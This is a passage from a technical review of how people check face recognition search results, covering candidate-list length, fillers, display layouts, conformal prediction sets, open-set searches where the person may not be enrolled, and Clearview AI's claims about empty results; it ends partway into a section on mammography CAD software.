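Poor images can reverse the result. Suppose the probe is a blurred still, and the right person is among the top 8 in 50% of searches and among the top 100 in 80%. If reviewers spot the right person in half of the short lists that include them, long lists will produce more correct identifications as long as reviewers spot the person in more than about 31% of the long lists that include them.

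The multiplication treats the two chances as independent, which they probably aren't. A longer list adds people the software ranked low, often because their appearance has changed a great deal or their photographs are of poor quality. Carragher and Hancock's results for mated pairs suggest that reviewers are likely to struggle with many of the same photographs, so they would find fewer of these people than the formula implies. For the same reason, the 45% for the short list may be slightly too low. White and colleagues put an earlier photograph on half of the lists whether or not the software would have found it, so their 50% includes some people who would never have reached a reviewer.

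Long lists also take much more work. The passport officers in the study checked about 60 lists a day, or 480 faces. With 100 faces per list, they would check 6,000. At 18 seconds for every eight faces, their daily reviewing time would rise from 18 minutes to three and three-quarter hours. A passport office could hardly justify that for routine applications, but a detective with a single probe from a murder case might be willing to spend an afternoon on 100 faces.

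### Why the strangers look so similar

White and colleagues' participants made many more mistakes than participants in an older test, who made errors on about 30% of lists even though they had ten faces to check. The photographs in the older test were taken minutes apart, which explains why its participants found the right person more often, but not why they did better on target-absent lists, where there is no earlier photograph to recognise. White and colleagues attribute that difference to how the strangers on the lists were chosen. In the older test, people had picked them from a small collection, while the passport software had taken the eight closest faces from more than a million.

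A result from the second experiment supports this explanation. People usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to compare, but accuracy was higher for non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than for Caucasian ones (48.1%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more faces to choose from when it looked for a Caucasian applicant's lookalikes. White and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they say the gallery's size may not be the cause.

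Like a bigger gallery, a better algorithm could make the reviewer's task harder by finding strangers who look more like the probe. According to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, false matches by current commercial systems with strict thresholds are likely to be rare but much harder for people to detect, because the two faces will probably share the features that people notice. Edakoth and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since people's sensitivity was lower on pairs that would pass the strictest threshold.

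Both sources concern strangers who score above a threshold, but most strangers on a fixed-length list would score below it. A list of 50 may include a few close lookalikes and many people who are easy to reject at a glance. A list's length is therefore an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Adding 42 easy faces to a list of eight takes more time and attention, but a single close lookalike among the first eight may cause more false identifications.

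### When the right person is rarely there

A candidate list can lack the right person because the software ranked them too low or because they were never in the gallery. A longer list helps only if they were ranked too low.

White and colleagues included the applicant in half the lists in their experiments, but they cite an estimate that only 1 in 400 British passport applications was fraudulent. Suppose an office makes 4,000 searches with eight-face lists, every fraudster already has a passport in the gallery under another name, and reviewers behave as they did in the experiment.

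| Searches for someone in the gallery | Lists with the right person | Correct picks | Wrong picks on other lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,800 | 900 | about 1,170 |
| 1 in 400 | 9 | 4 or 5 | about 2,120 |

A little over four picks in ten are correct in the first row, compared with about one in 500 in the second. The second row shows why experimental error rates shouldn't be carried over to an office. It doesn't predict what would happen there, because an office that flagged more than half of its applicants would soon notice. A reviewer who checks 60 lists a day would see a list with a fraudster on it only about once every seven working days. Reviewers who see matches so rarely probably become much readier to say "not there", which would prevent most of the wrong picks but also make them more likely to overlook the few real matches. White and colleagues warn that detection in actual use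 may be substantially poorer than in their tests.

When matches are this rare, extending the list from 8 to 100 candidates adds very few correct matches. Under the assumptions above, the right person would appear on 0.7 more lists out of 4,000, and reviewers would have 368,000 more faces to check, or more than half a million for each additional fraudster listed. The longer list would be easier to justify in a search for a suspect who very likely has a police record.

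### Comparing a candidate list with a police line-up

A police line-up usually has one suspect among several people known to be innocent, called fillers. If there are five fillers, a witness who guesses at random has a five-in-six chance of picking one of them, and the police will know that choice is wrong.

Stewart and Kukucka point out that everyone on a candidate list is a potential suspect. They quote the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells, who compared a line-up containing only suspects to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". A reviewer who guesses from a list that doesn't include the target always picks someone the police could investigate, and the choice itself doesn't show that it was a guess.

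The comparison with a police line-up has limits. A witness relies on memory, while a reviewer can look at both images for as long as they like and ask a colleague to check. Police also usually have some other reason to suspect the person in a line-up, whereas a candidate may be on the list only because of their face, which makes a mistaken pick from the list worse in that respect.

Adding people known to be innocent ("fillers") to candidate lists, as Stewart and Kukucka suggest, would let an agency estimate how often its reviewers pick the wrong person. Suppose it adds four fillers to each list of eight candidates, and over 1,000 lists reviewers pick a candidate 200 times and a filler 60 times. Each list has about twice as many wrong candidates as fillers. If the two are equally tempting, reviewers should pick wrong candidates about twice as often as fillers, so roughly 120 of the 200 candidate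 picks would be wrong.

The estimate depends on the fillers looking as much like the probe as the wrong candidates do, which will be hard to achieve. The software takes its candidates from millions of people. If the agency has photographs of only a few thousand people who died before the crime, the closest of them will usually look less like the probe. Reviewers will reject them more easily, and the agency will underestimate its errors. Fillers also make the list longer. An agency could avoid this by replacing the lowest-ranked candidates with fillers, but that would sometimes remove the right person.

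Fillers reveal false identifications but not missed matches. White and colleagues suggest measuring misses by inserting known matches into reviewers' lists. They also propose building such tests into the software so that agencies can select the best reviewers, since reviewers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% in their second experiment.

### Warning that the person may be absent

Stewart and Kukucka also want software to remind users that the perpetrator may not be on the list, as police do with witnesses. Just letting users answer that nobody matches doesn't seem to be enough. White and colleagues' untrained participants and Stewart and Kukucka's participants all had that option, but when the right person was absent, they still picked a stranger more often than not.

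A warning could be more effective if it gave a number, such as the share of the agency's recent searches that led to a confirmed match. Neither study compared people who were warned with people who weren't, so the case for warnings rests on research with witnesses. A warning might simply make reviewers more reluctant to pick anyone, which would reduce false identifications but leave more offenders unidentified.

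### Showing one face at a time

When witnesses see all the faces together, they may pick whoever looks most like the person they remember, even if the resemblance is weak. Showing the faces one at a time is meant to make them judge each face on its own. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this method for face searches too.

Naser and colleagues tested this idea with lists of 50. They recruited 180 untrained people and assigned 20 to each of nine versions of the task. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list that showed the candidates in a grid, in groups of four, or one at a time. The paper gives the grid size as eight in some places and six in others. Participants could click on any candidate to see it next to the original face. Everyone completed ten lists, five of which included the right person.

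People who used the grid answered 67% of lists correctly, compared with 56% for those who saw four faces at a time and 57% for those who saw one. The grid's lead was larger on lists that did not include the right person. On lists that did, grid users still scored higher, but the differences between layouts were not significant. The table shows how often participants picked a stranger when the right person was absent, depending on whether they saw no similarity percentages, saw them, or saw them with an instruction to ignore them.

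| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

Naser and colleagues conclude that the grid is the better design, but the single-face layout did badly only when percentages were on the screen. Without them, it led to fewer false identifications than either of the other layouts, although people found the right person slightly less often than with the grid (56% against 62%). This resembles the usual result with witnesses, who make fewer correct and incorrect identifications when they see faces one at a time. Each figure comes from only 20 people, and the apparent link between the layout and the effect of percentages was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The experiment is therefore evidence against showing single faces with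 percentages, but it doesn't establish whether single faces work without them, which is closer to what Stewart and Kukucka propose.

The percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy, but telling people to ignore them changed how some participants worked. Among those given this instruction, people who saw one face at a time opened the side-by-side view about 47 times over the ten lists, compared with 11 times for people who used the grid. The extra checking did not make them more accurate. Across the whole experiment, people who made more of these comparisons did slightly worse, perhaps because people check more when they are unsure.

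The task also differed from police work. Participants had to remember the probe face or click to see it again, and the researchers stopped them after three and a half minutes. Many of the faces were artificial, generated from photographs of real people. A trained officer with the probe always in view might be less affected by the layout.

### How better algorithms change the trade-off

When White and colleagues ran their study, the leading algorithms in NIST's benchmark put the right person in the top ten in 80% to 97% of searches. A longer list could at that time add many correct matches that the software had ranked too low. In NIST's later test of the Clearview algorithm, listing candidates beyond the first could have raised the share of searches that found the right person by at most 0.08 percentage points for frontal mugshots and 4.4 for profile mugshots.

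The argument for long lists now depends mainly on poor images, which are common in criminal investigations. An agency that returns 50 faces for every probe, however clear, makes its reviewers do as much work for a passport photograph as for a blurred still.

A fixed-length list contains just as many faces when the person isn't in the gallery, however good the software is. Better software also doesn't make people better at comparing faces. If the right person is on the list 99.9% of the time and a reviewer then finds them half the time, the search succeeds only about half the time, and almost all of the failures are now reviewer errors. Reviewers may do better if they know that a modern algorithm rarely ranks the right person below first place, but the passport experiments can't show this because White and colleagues shuffled the order of the faces.

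## Lists whose length varies with the system's uncertainty

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a short list of options when the system is sure and a longer one when it is not. The designer decides in advance how often the list should contain the right answer. Researchers developed the method mainly for classifiers, programs that assign an image or a text to one of a known set of labels, and the main experiments with people have used objects, emotions and names instead of faces.

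### How the method builds a list

A classifier gives each label a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. They are often overconfident, so a designer can't simply list labels until the total reaches 90%. Conformal prediction corrects for this with a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that the classifier did not see in training. In the basic version that Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe, the designer chooses α, the share of lists that may miss the right answer, and then takes these steps:

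1. Run the classifier on each of the *n* calibration cases and record one minus the probability it gave the true label. A high score means that the classifier did badly on that case.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the cut-off.
3. For a new case, calculate one minus the probability of every possible label, and list the labels that do not exceed the cut-off.

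Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the designer wants 90% coverage, so α is 0.1. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Probabilities for a new case | Labels listed |
|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.04 and smaller ones | 1 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.10 for each of ten labels | 0 |

The list in the last row is empty because the classifier is too uncertain to favour any of the ten labels, although one of them is correct. The length of a list is therefore an unreliable measure of uncertainty, because the list grows as the classifier becomes less certain and can then become empty.

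Designers commonly force the list to contain at least one label, according to *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026). They can also change the score. The experiments by Cresswell and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, described below, used a variant called RAPS, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label downwards and penalises long lists. With this score, ten nearly equally likely labels usually produce a list of several. But RAPS also multiplies the probability of the label it is testing by a random number between 0 and 1. If the cut-off is 0.90 and the top label has a probability of 0.99, the system returns an empty list about one time in eleven, even though the classifier is almost certain. Designers can prevent this, but readers who don't know which version is running can't tell what an empty list means.

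### What 90% coverage promises

The guarantee depends on the new case resembling the calibration cases. More exactly, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Line up the 99 calibration scores with the score that the new case's true label would get. The new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. Whenever it is, it does not exceed the cut-off, and the right label is on the list. Ties can only raise the chance. In symbols, if *y* is the right label and *C*(*x*) is the list for case *x*,

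P(*y* is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α

This argument holds even for a poor classifier. One that ranked 20 labels at random could still achieve 90% coverage by listing about 18 of them.

The guarantee applies to the average over many cases. If lists contain the right answer in 95% of 900 easy cases and 45% of 100 hard ones, the average is exactly 90%, but a reviewer with a hard case has only a 45% chance of finding the right answer on the list. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold within a subgroup, such as the cases that get long lists.

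Even specialists attach probabilities to single lists, which the guarantee doesn't support. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives an example in which a list of two diseases at the 95% level means that the patient has one of them "with 95% probability". Cresswell and colleagues used similar wording with their participants, introducing lists with "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". An empty list shows the problem, because it cannot contain the answer however high the coverage is.

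The average is also over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With only 99 cases, the long-run coverage of a particular system could easily be 87% or 93%. A larger calibration set narrows this range.

### Conformal lists against three fixed suggestions

To test whether varying the length helps people, Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 people recruited online. Participants named objects in photographs that they saw for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or identified what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers set the conformal cut-off so that both kinds of list would contain the right answer about equally often. They told participants this rate and showed the correct answer after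 each response.

| Task | Right answer among the three | Right answer on conformal list | Average length of conformal list | Advantage of conformal list, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal lists on all three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three suggestions. The classifier's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better to accept it. They were more accurate than the classifier only on the briefly shown objects. Conformal lists did not consistently save time.

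The gain came mostly from lists with a single label. When the researchers used a less efficient version that raised the average list length for emotions from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of any given length, but fewer lists had only one label. A better classifier also helped the conformal group much more than the group with fixed lists, because it produced more one-label lists for the conformal group, while the fixed lists still had three labels.

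Neither group in the trial saw the classifier's probabilities or its ranking. A person given three unordered suggestions can't tell which one the classifier rated most likely, whereas a one-label list reveals this, as does an ordinary ranked list with scores like the one in the search for Marcia. The trial therefore shows that a conformal list is better than a fixed list without ranks or scores, but not how it compares with the displays most face search systems use.

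Participants used the stated coverage to decide how far to rely on the list. On the three tasks, they were told to expect the answer in the list about 94%, 92% and 98% of the time, and they chose a listed label 95%, 92% and 99% of the time. But they didn't necessarily know which lists to reject. On objects that the classifier recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with conformal lists tended to do worse than people without help.

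### Against ranked lists with probabilities

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to see no predictions, the classifier's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal list with a target coverage of 95%. The top label and the top ten came with probabilities, while the conformal list was in order of confidence but showed no probabilities. Each person labelled 16 images from a choice of 1,000 labels and could search for a label that wasn't on the list.

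Twelve of the 16 images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, and the classifier's training and calibration had included no such images. The table gives the researchers' estimates of accuracy, with the images grouped by their difficulty for the classifier and the length of their conformal lists.

| Images | Average length of conformal list | Top label | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
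| Hard, undistorted, shorter lists | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Easy, distorted | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, distorted, shorter lists | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, distorted, longer lists | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

For easy distorted images, where the classifier's first choice was always right, the extra labels on the conformal list only hindered people. The conformal list did best on hard images, although its lead in the first row is within the margin of error. Accuracy with the list on hard undistorted images fell to 53% when the lists averaged about 52 labels.

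On the hard distorted images, the conformal lists contained the right label more often than the top-ten lists did. The conformal lists contained it for nine images in ten. The top-ten lists contained it for six in ten of the images with shorter conformal lists and two in ten of those with longer ones. Cresswell and colleagues had kept coverage about equal, but here part of the conformal lists' advantage must come from including the right label more often. A fixed list of 30 or 90 labels might have had the same effect. People without any predictions got 52% of the images in the last row right, so a list of 91 labels didn't improve their accuracy, and ten mostly wrong suggestions lowered it.

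Over all images, people were similarly accurate with the three kinds of help, at 63%, 64% and 66%, compared with 41% with no help. They also said they would pay similar amounts to have the same display in another round, with averages of $1.70 for the top label, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for the conformal list. These amounts were roughly twice what each display had added to their earnings.

The lists also influenced where people looked for answers. With distorted images, about 3% of those who saw a single suggestion took all their answers from the classifier, compared with 25% of those who saw ten and 48% of those who saw a conformal list. A longer list seems to give people less reason to search beyond it. Relying on the list is sensible when it nearly always contains the answer, but it is risky in face search, because a reviewer who looks only within the list will never conclude that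 the right person is not on it.

### Restricting people to the list

If the list usually contains the right answer, a designer could forbid answers outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about noisy images from 16 categories. Some people could choose only from the list, while others could also select "Other" and then pick any category. When a list was empty, everyone could choose any category.

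People who had to choose from the list did better than people who could answer outside it, at every cut-off in the useful range. Answering outside the list helps only when the right answer is missing from it, and people can't reliably tell when that is. If the list contains the answer for 95 images out of 100, someone who leaves it ten times might correctly answer three of the five images whose answers are missing but abandon a correct option on four others, for a net loss.

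The researchers also looked for the cut-off at which people made the fewest mistakes, instead of fixing the coverage in advance. The trade-off between *p* and *h* applies here too, since a stricter cut-off drops the right answer more often but makes it easier to find when it is there. Their calibration set of 120 images allows 120 different cut-offs. To avoid testing each one separately, their algorithm starts in the middle. The researchers assume that a person who finds the right answer on a list of five would also have found it on any shorter list that still contained it. Each answer then gives information about at least half of the remaining cut-offs, so about seven answers are enough to cover all 120. Nobody can check this assumption for the same person and the same image, but on average people did better with shorter lists that contained the answer, unless the images were very easy.

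Average accuracy hides one harm of restricting people to the options on a list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) point out in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* that the restriction can make someone fail who would have been right without help. They propose a way to keep such cases below a chosen rate, and found that reducing this harm also lowers accuracy.

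Restricting people to the list would do much more harm in a face search. Every image in the experiment belonged to one of the 16 categories, but a suspect may have no photograph in the gallery. An officer who had to choose from the list could then only name the wrong person. The finding in favour of restriction therefore does not carry over to face searches, where "none of these" must remain a possible answer.

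### What to do with several options

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a conformal list is underdefined. A decision-maker given three labels cannot tell from the list or its guarantee how likely each one is.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of user. An expert verifier always picks the right label if it is on the list, while a random guesser picks any listed label. With the three suggestions in Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, the verifier would score 94% and the guesser about 31%. The real participants scored 55%. Removing a wrong option might help such people much more than including the right label a few percentage points more often.

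A list can also be shortened by replacing several specific labels with a broader one, such as "dog" for three breeds. In *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025), the authors compared 500 pairs of lists from each of two datasets and preferred the version with broader labels slightly more often. This is weak evidence because they were rating their own method, and their preference doesn't show that broader labels improve decisions. The approach also doesn't carry over to face databases, where identities have no such hierarchy. *Conformal Policy Control* (March 2026) still cited studies from 2023 and 2024 as its evidence that variable-length lists help people, and acknowledged a gap between progress on the methods and their practical impact.

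### When the person may not be in the database

In these experiments, the right answer was always one of the available labels, which researchers call a closed-set problem. Police searches are open-set, because the person in the probe may not be enrolled. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) defines closed-set identification as selecting the highest-scoring identity, whereas an open-set system must be able to reject the probe as unenrolled.

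An agency could apply conformal prediction directly to similarity scores. It would take 99 pairs of photographs, with both photographs in each pair showing the same enrolled person, sort the pairs by similarity, and use the tenth-lowest score as its cut-off. The list would include every gallery entry with at least that score. If the person is enrolled and the search resembles the calibration pairs, the right entry will be on the list at least 90% of the time.

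This is an ordinary threshold, chosen to limit misses, and it doesn't limit how many strangers are returned. If one stranger in 100,000 reaches the cut-off, a search of a million people returns an average of ten strangers and a search of ten million returns an average of 100, with the same 90% guarantee. The length of the list would then depend partly on the size of the gallery, and a reviewer could mistake a long list for a sign of a poor probe.

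If the agency instead converts the scores into probabilities, as classifiers do, a search for someone who isn't enrolled can give a more misleading result. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In a gallery of three people with scores of 8, 4 and 3, the first gets a probability of about 98%. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between the scores matter. The first person is still the only one listed, even if a score of 5 means a poor resemblance. The calculation assumes that one of the three is the person in the probe, so someone who resembles that person poorly, but much more than the others do, looks like an almost certain match.

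Coverage falls when some of the people in the probes are not enrolled. If half the people in 1,000 probes are not enrolled, 90% coverage for the other half means that 450 lists contain the right person, or 45% of all searches. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove a general bound in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. When the share of unenrolled people is at least α, the nominal error rate, overall coverage can't exceed one minus that share, and it may be lower by as much as α. In this example α is 10%, so overall coverage is between 40% and 50%.

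Face recognition researchers have looked for better ways to detect that someone isn't enrolled. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, called it a widespread misconception that a threshold on one-to-one similarity scores solves the problem. In their test, a statistical model designed to reject unknown people did better. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) proposes predicting enrolment from agreement about who ranks first, and claims this is more accurate than a score threshold. It also says that open-set face identification has received little dedicated attention and has no standard protocol.

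One difficulty is that the length of a list doesn't show the reviewer why the search was uncertain. *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes three causes: a poor image, a probe that resembles several people in the gallery, and a score near the acceptance threshold. A border officer with a poor image can take another photograph, but an investigator with a still from a shop camera usually can't. If two people in the gallery look alike, even a perfect new photograph may not help.

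### An entry for somebody new

Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding an entry to the list, called the joker, that stands for every identity not in the data. On a police screen it might read "possibly not in the database". The system includes the joker unless there is enough evidence that the person is already known. If there is strong evidence that the person is new, the joker is the only entry.

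The simplest test for a known person uses only how often each person appears in the data. With *n* images and *M* people who appear exactly once, it calculates

(*M* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

With 99 images and four people who appear only once, the result is 5 / 100, or 5%. If the new image shows a new person, it is one of five images, out of 100, whose subject appears only once. If each of the 100 images was equally likely to arrive last, the last one would be among those five only 5% of the time. A designer who accepts a 5% error from this test can leave the joker out. Stronger versions of the test also factor in how unusual the new face looks.

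Xie and colleagues tried the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary conformal lists fell short of the target when there were few reference images and new faces were therefore common, but lists with the joker met it throughout. The experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would take the joker seriously when a convincing lookalike appeared beside it.

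The simple test would also fail on many identification databases. If a passport database holds one photograph of each person, then *M* equals *n*, the formula gives 100%, and the joker appears on every list, where it is a correct but nearly useless warning. Xie and colleagues' version of the stronger test learns what a familiar face looks like from people with at least two photographs, and a database with one photograph per person has none. Police galleries with repeated bookings are more suitable, although people booked often may be easier to recognise than those booked once.

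### Finding the right calibration cases

Even with a joker, the calibration cases must resemble the searches. Zhang and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage, but their lists for distorted images tended to reach about 80%, and only because the lists grew much longer. An agency that calibrated on frontal mugshots and then searched with stills from shop cameras could expect a similar shortfall, and it would not notice unless it knew who was in the stills.

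An agency's solved cases provide realistic but biased examples for calibration, because they were often solved when the software ranked the right person high and a reviewer spotted them. People whom the software scored low are more likely to remain unidentified and so be missing from the calibration set. The resulting cut-off will be too strict, and the lists will miss more people than the stated coverage suggests. To avoid this, the agency would need probe images from the same cameras, showing people it had identified without face search, for instance from fingerprints or an arrest at the scene.

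## What people infer from an empty result

A police officer whose face search returns nobody might conclude that the person is not in the database, that the photograph was too poor, or that the software does not work. Clearview AI sells police a face search engine that uses photographs from the internet. In its *Clearview FAQ*, an undated handout that seems to come from 2019, the company told officers that they would "almost never get a false positive" and that a search would produce either a correct match or no results.

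### What Clearview's users see

The handout describes three outcomes: no results, "similar" results and "possible" results. It doesn't explain whether "similar" or "possible" means the closer resemblance. Officers could see a score, called "delta", only by holding the cursor over either label. Unlike with most similarity scores, a lower delta means higher confidence in the match. According to a Clearview AI sales sheet, results appear in order of similarity, with links to their source websites.

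Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, did not mention a score when he described the app's screen to the US House Science Committee in June 2020. In his example, a search for a Rembrandt self-portrait returned 325 pictures, each linked to its source, and he wrote that this was "the extent of what a user sees" (Ekeland, 2020). Clearview may have removed the delta number by then, or the number may have appeared only on the desktop version, since his example came from an iPhone, which has no cursor.

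Users could not change the threshold. A month earlier, Ekeland (2020) had sent Senator Edward Markey a report by a three-person panel that tested the software for the company. The panel described the confidence level as fixed at 99.6%. In his letter to the committee, Ekeland gave 99.6% as the share of faces that Clearview's algorithm identified correctly when the company itself ran a public benchmark. Clearview AI's *Stop Searching. Start Solving* (2021), a set of sales slides, calls 99.5% a "confidence interval", and the handout gives accuracy as 98.6%. A threshold and a success rate are different quantities, and an officer would not learn from any of these figures how closely two faces had to match before one appeared on the screen.

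Clearview told officers that a search might return nothing because the photograph was blurred or taken from a bad angle, or because the database did not yet contain a picture of the person. It advised them to try again in a week or two, because it was adding millions of photographs a day. It also put its "hit rate" at 30% to 60%. If that is the share of searches that found a match, 40% to 70% found none, so officers must have been used to blank results.

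Current users see a similar display, judging by the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). Investigators at the Bureau of Indian Affairs upload a photograph and receive links to pictures of similar faces, ranked by similarity score. They must treat the results as leads and verify them independently. The department does not specify whether investigators see the scores or what appears when a search finds nobody, and it sets out no steps for following up an empty result.

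### Why a returned face looks vetted

People who use a fixed-length list can learn that it fills up no matter whom they search for. If some searches return nothing, a face that does appear has evidently passed a test, and Clearview had told officers that such faces were almost always correct.

Passing the test is evidence, but its strength depends on how often the people sought are in the gallery. Suppose that only 50 of an agency's 1,000 searches are for people in the gallery, that the software finds 90% of them, and that it returns the wrong person in 1% of the other searches. The agency would get 45 correct results and about 10 wrong ones, so about one result in six would be wrong even though searches for people outside the gallery would "almost never" produce a false positive.

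The panel's test could not establish that Clearview returns either the right person or nobody. The panel searched for 834 American legislators among 2.8 billion images and judged the top two matches correct every time. But legislators have clear portraits and many pictures online. To find out whether the software returns nothing when it should, the panel would have had to search for people who were not in the database. Adam Harvey, a face recognition researcher, told BuzzFeed News that the report did not contain enough information to validate Clearview's claim.

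POGO's *Face Recognition Is Far from the Sci-Fi Super-Tool Its Sellers Claim* calls the promise that a search will return either a correct match or no result "false and incredibly dangerous", because police who believe it may put immense weight on any match. It contrasts the handout, which assured officers that a photograph should work even in bad lighting, with Clearview AI's *Clearview Search Tips*, which lists poor lighting, low resolution and steep camera angles as causes of inaccurate results. The company tells users to expect fewer identifications from such images and to examine the results with extra caution.

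POGO also quotes several police departments that found the software disappointing, but some of their complaints are consistent with what Clearview promised. A police chief in Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, told BuzzFeed News that he had searched with his own photographs and got no matches, and that the software didn't seem to work as advertised. (POGO attributes the same complaint to a lieutenant.) However, "no results" was one of the two outcomes Clearview had promised. His search shows that the software can fail to find people, but POGO is warning about the software returning the wrong person's face. Other departments' reports of inaccurate results are better evidence of that problem.

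Clearview's defence is that it never offered its results as proof. The handout calls them "indicative and not definitive" and tells police they must do further research, as does the code of conduct that Ekeland sent to the committee. In an earlier letter, Ekeland (2020) stressed that the tool only gives an investigator a web address to follow up and confirm. He later added that the company knew of no false identification that had led to an arrest, and that anyone can easily check a face match "with the naked eye". White and colleagues' study provides evidence against the last point, since its passport reviewers picked a stranger on roughly half of the lists that didn't include the right person. The committee's leaders remained concerned that Clearview's protocols for ensuring accuracy "may be inadequate", according to Identity Week's *Science Committee slams Clearview AI contract*.

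The disclaimer and the promise also conflict, because an officer who believes that wrong matches almost never happen has little reason to check each one thoroughly.

### The chance that the person is in the gallery after all

Suppose that software runs 1,000 searches, that half of the people searched for are in the gallery, and that the software misses 10% of those. It fails to return the right person in 550 searches, 50 for people it missed and 500 for people who aren't in the gallery. If all 550 searches come back empty, the chance that a person with an empty result is in the gallery is 50 in 550, or about 9%. If poor images raise the miss rate to 60%, the software misses 300 people, and the chance rises to 300 in 800, or 37.5%.

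In general, if *e* is the chance that the person is in the gallery before the search and *m* is the share of enrolled people that the software misses, the chance after a blank is

*em* / (*em* + 1 − *e*)

| Miss rate | 1 in 10 people enrolled | Half enrolled | 9 in 10 enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 60% | 6% | 37.5% | 84% |

The bottom right cell could describe a search that uses a poor still from a shop camera to look for a man police believe they have arrested before. If the search returns no matches, he is still very likely to be in the gallery.

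The formula assumes that false candidates are equally likely whether or not the person is enrolled. A search for somebody the software misses comes back empty only if no stranger reaches the threshold. In the earlier example with a million people in the gallery, 63% of searches returned at least one stranger. At that rate, only about 202 of the 550 searches would come back empty, but the proportion removed would be the same for enrolled and unenrolled people, so the answer would still be 9%.

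The assumption can fail because an image too poor to match the right person may also produce low scores for strangers. Suppose the system fails to match 50 people who are in the gallery, and all 50 searches come back empty, while half of the 500 searches for people outside the gallery return a stranger. Then 50 of the 300 empty results are for people in the gallery, so the chance that the person is in the gallery rises to 17%.

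A miss rate measured on one kind of photograph can be badly wrong for another. NIST measured miss rates for Clearview's algorithm with a strict threshold. If half the people searched for are in the database, those rates mean that after an empty result, the chance that the person is in the database anyway is about 0.2% for a frontal mugshot and 11% for a profile one.

An agency cannot work out from its hit rate alone how likely it is that someone is in the database after a search comes back blank. For example, an agency might have a hit rate of 45%, the middle of Clearview's range, with every hit correct. If half of the people it searches for are in the database, the software finds 90% of them, and a blank leaves a 9% chance that the person is there. If nine in ten are in the database, the software finds only half of them, and a blank leaves an 82% chance. Officers would see the same number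 of blanks in both cases.

An empty result can also count in a suspect's favour. Suppose police suspect a man whose photograph is in the gallery, and think there is a 50% chance that he is the person in the still. If the software would return him 90% of the time when he is that person, his absence from the results lowers the chance to about 9%. If the image is poor and the software would miss him 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 37.5%. An investigator who treats every empty result as a failed search ignores this evidence.

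Repeated searches also raise the chance of a false match. BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview advised officers to retry after a blank and told them in marketing emails that running more searches made them more likely to match a suspect. A retry can succeed because the database has grown, but the new photographs also include more strangers who could be matched by mistake. If each batch of new photographs has a 2% chance of producing a false candidate, a dozen retries have a 22% chance of producing at least one. An officer who stops at the first face and forgets the earlier blanks will trust that face too much.

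### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Researchers have studied how people respond when breast screening software gives no warning. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, or leaves the image unmarked if it finds none. A human reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what readers do when the software fails. The researchers chose 60 cases that included an unusually large number of the software's mistakes. Thirty of the women had cancer. The software had marked the right place in 10 of these cases, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in the other 9. Twenty professional readers saw the films with the software's output. They missed far more cancers than expected, so the researchers asked 19 other readers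 to judge the same films without the output. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

| Films | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
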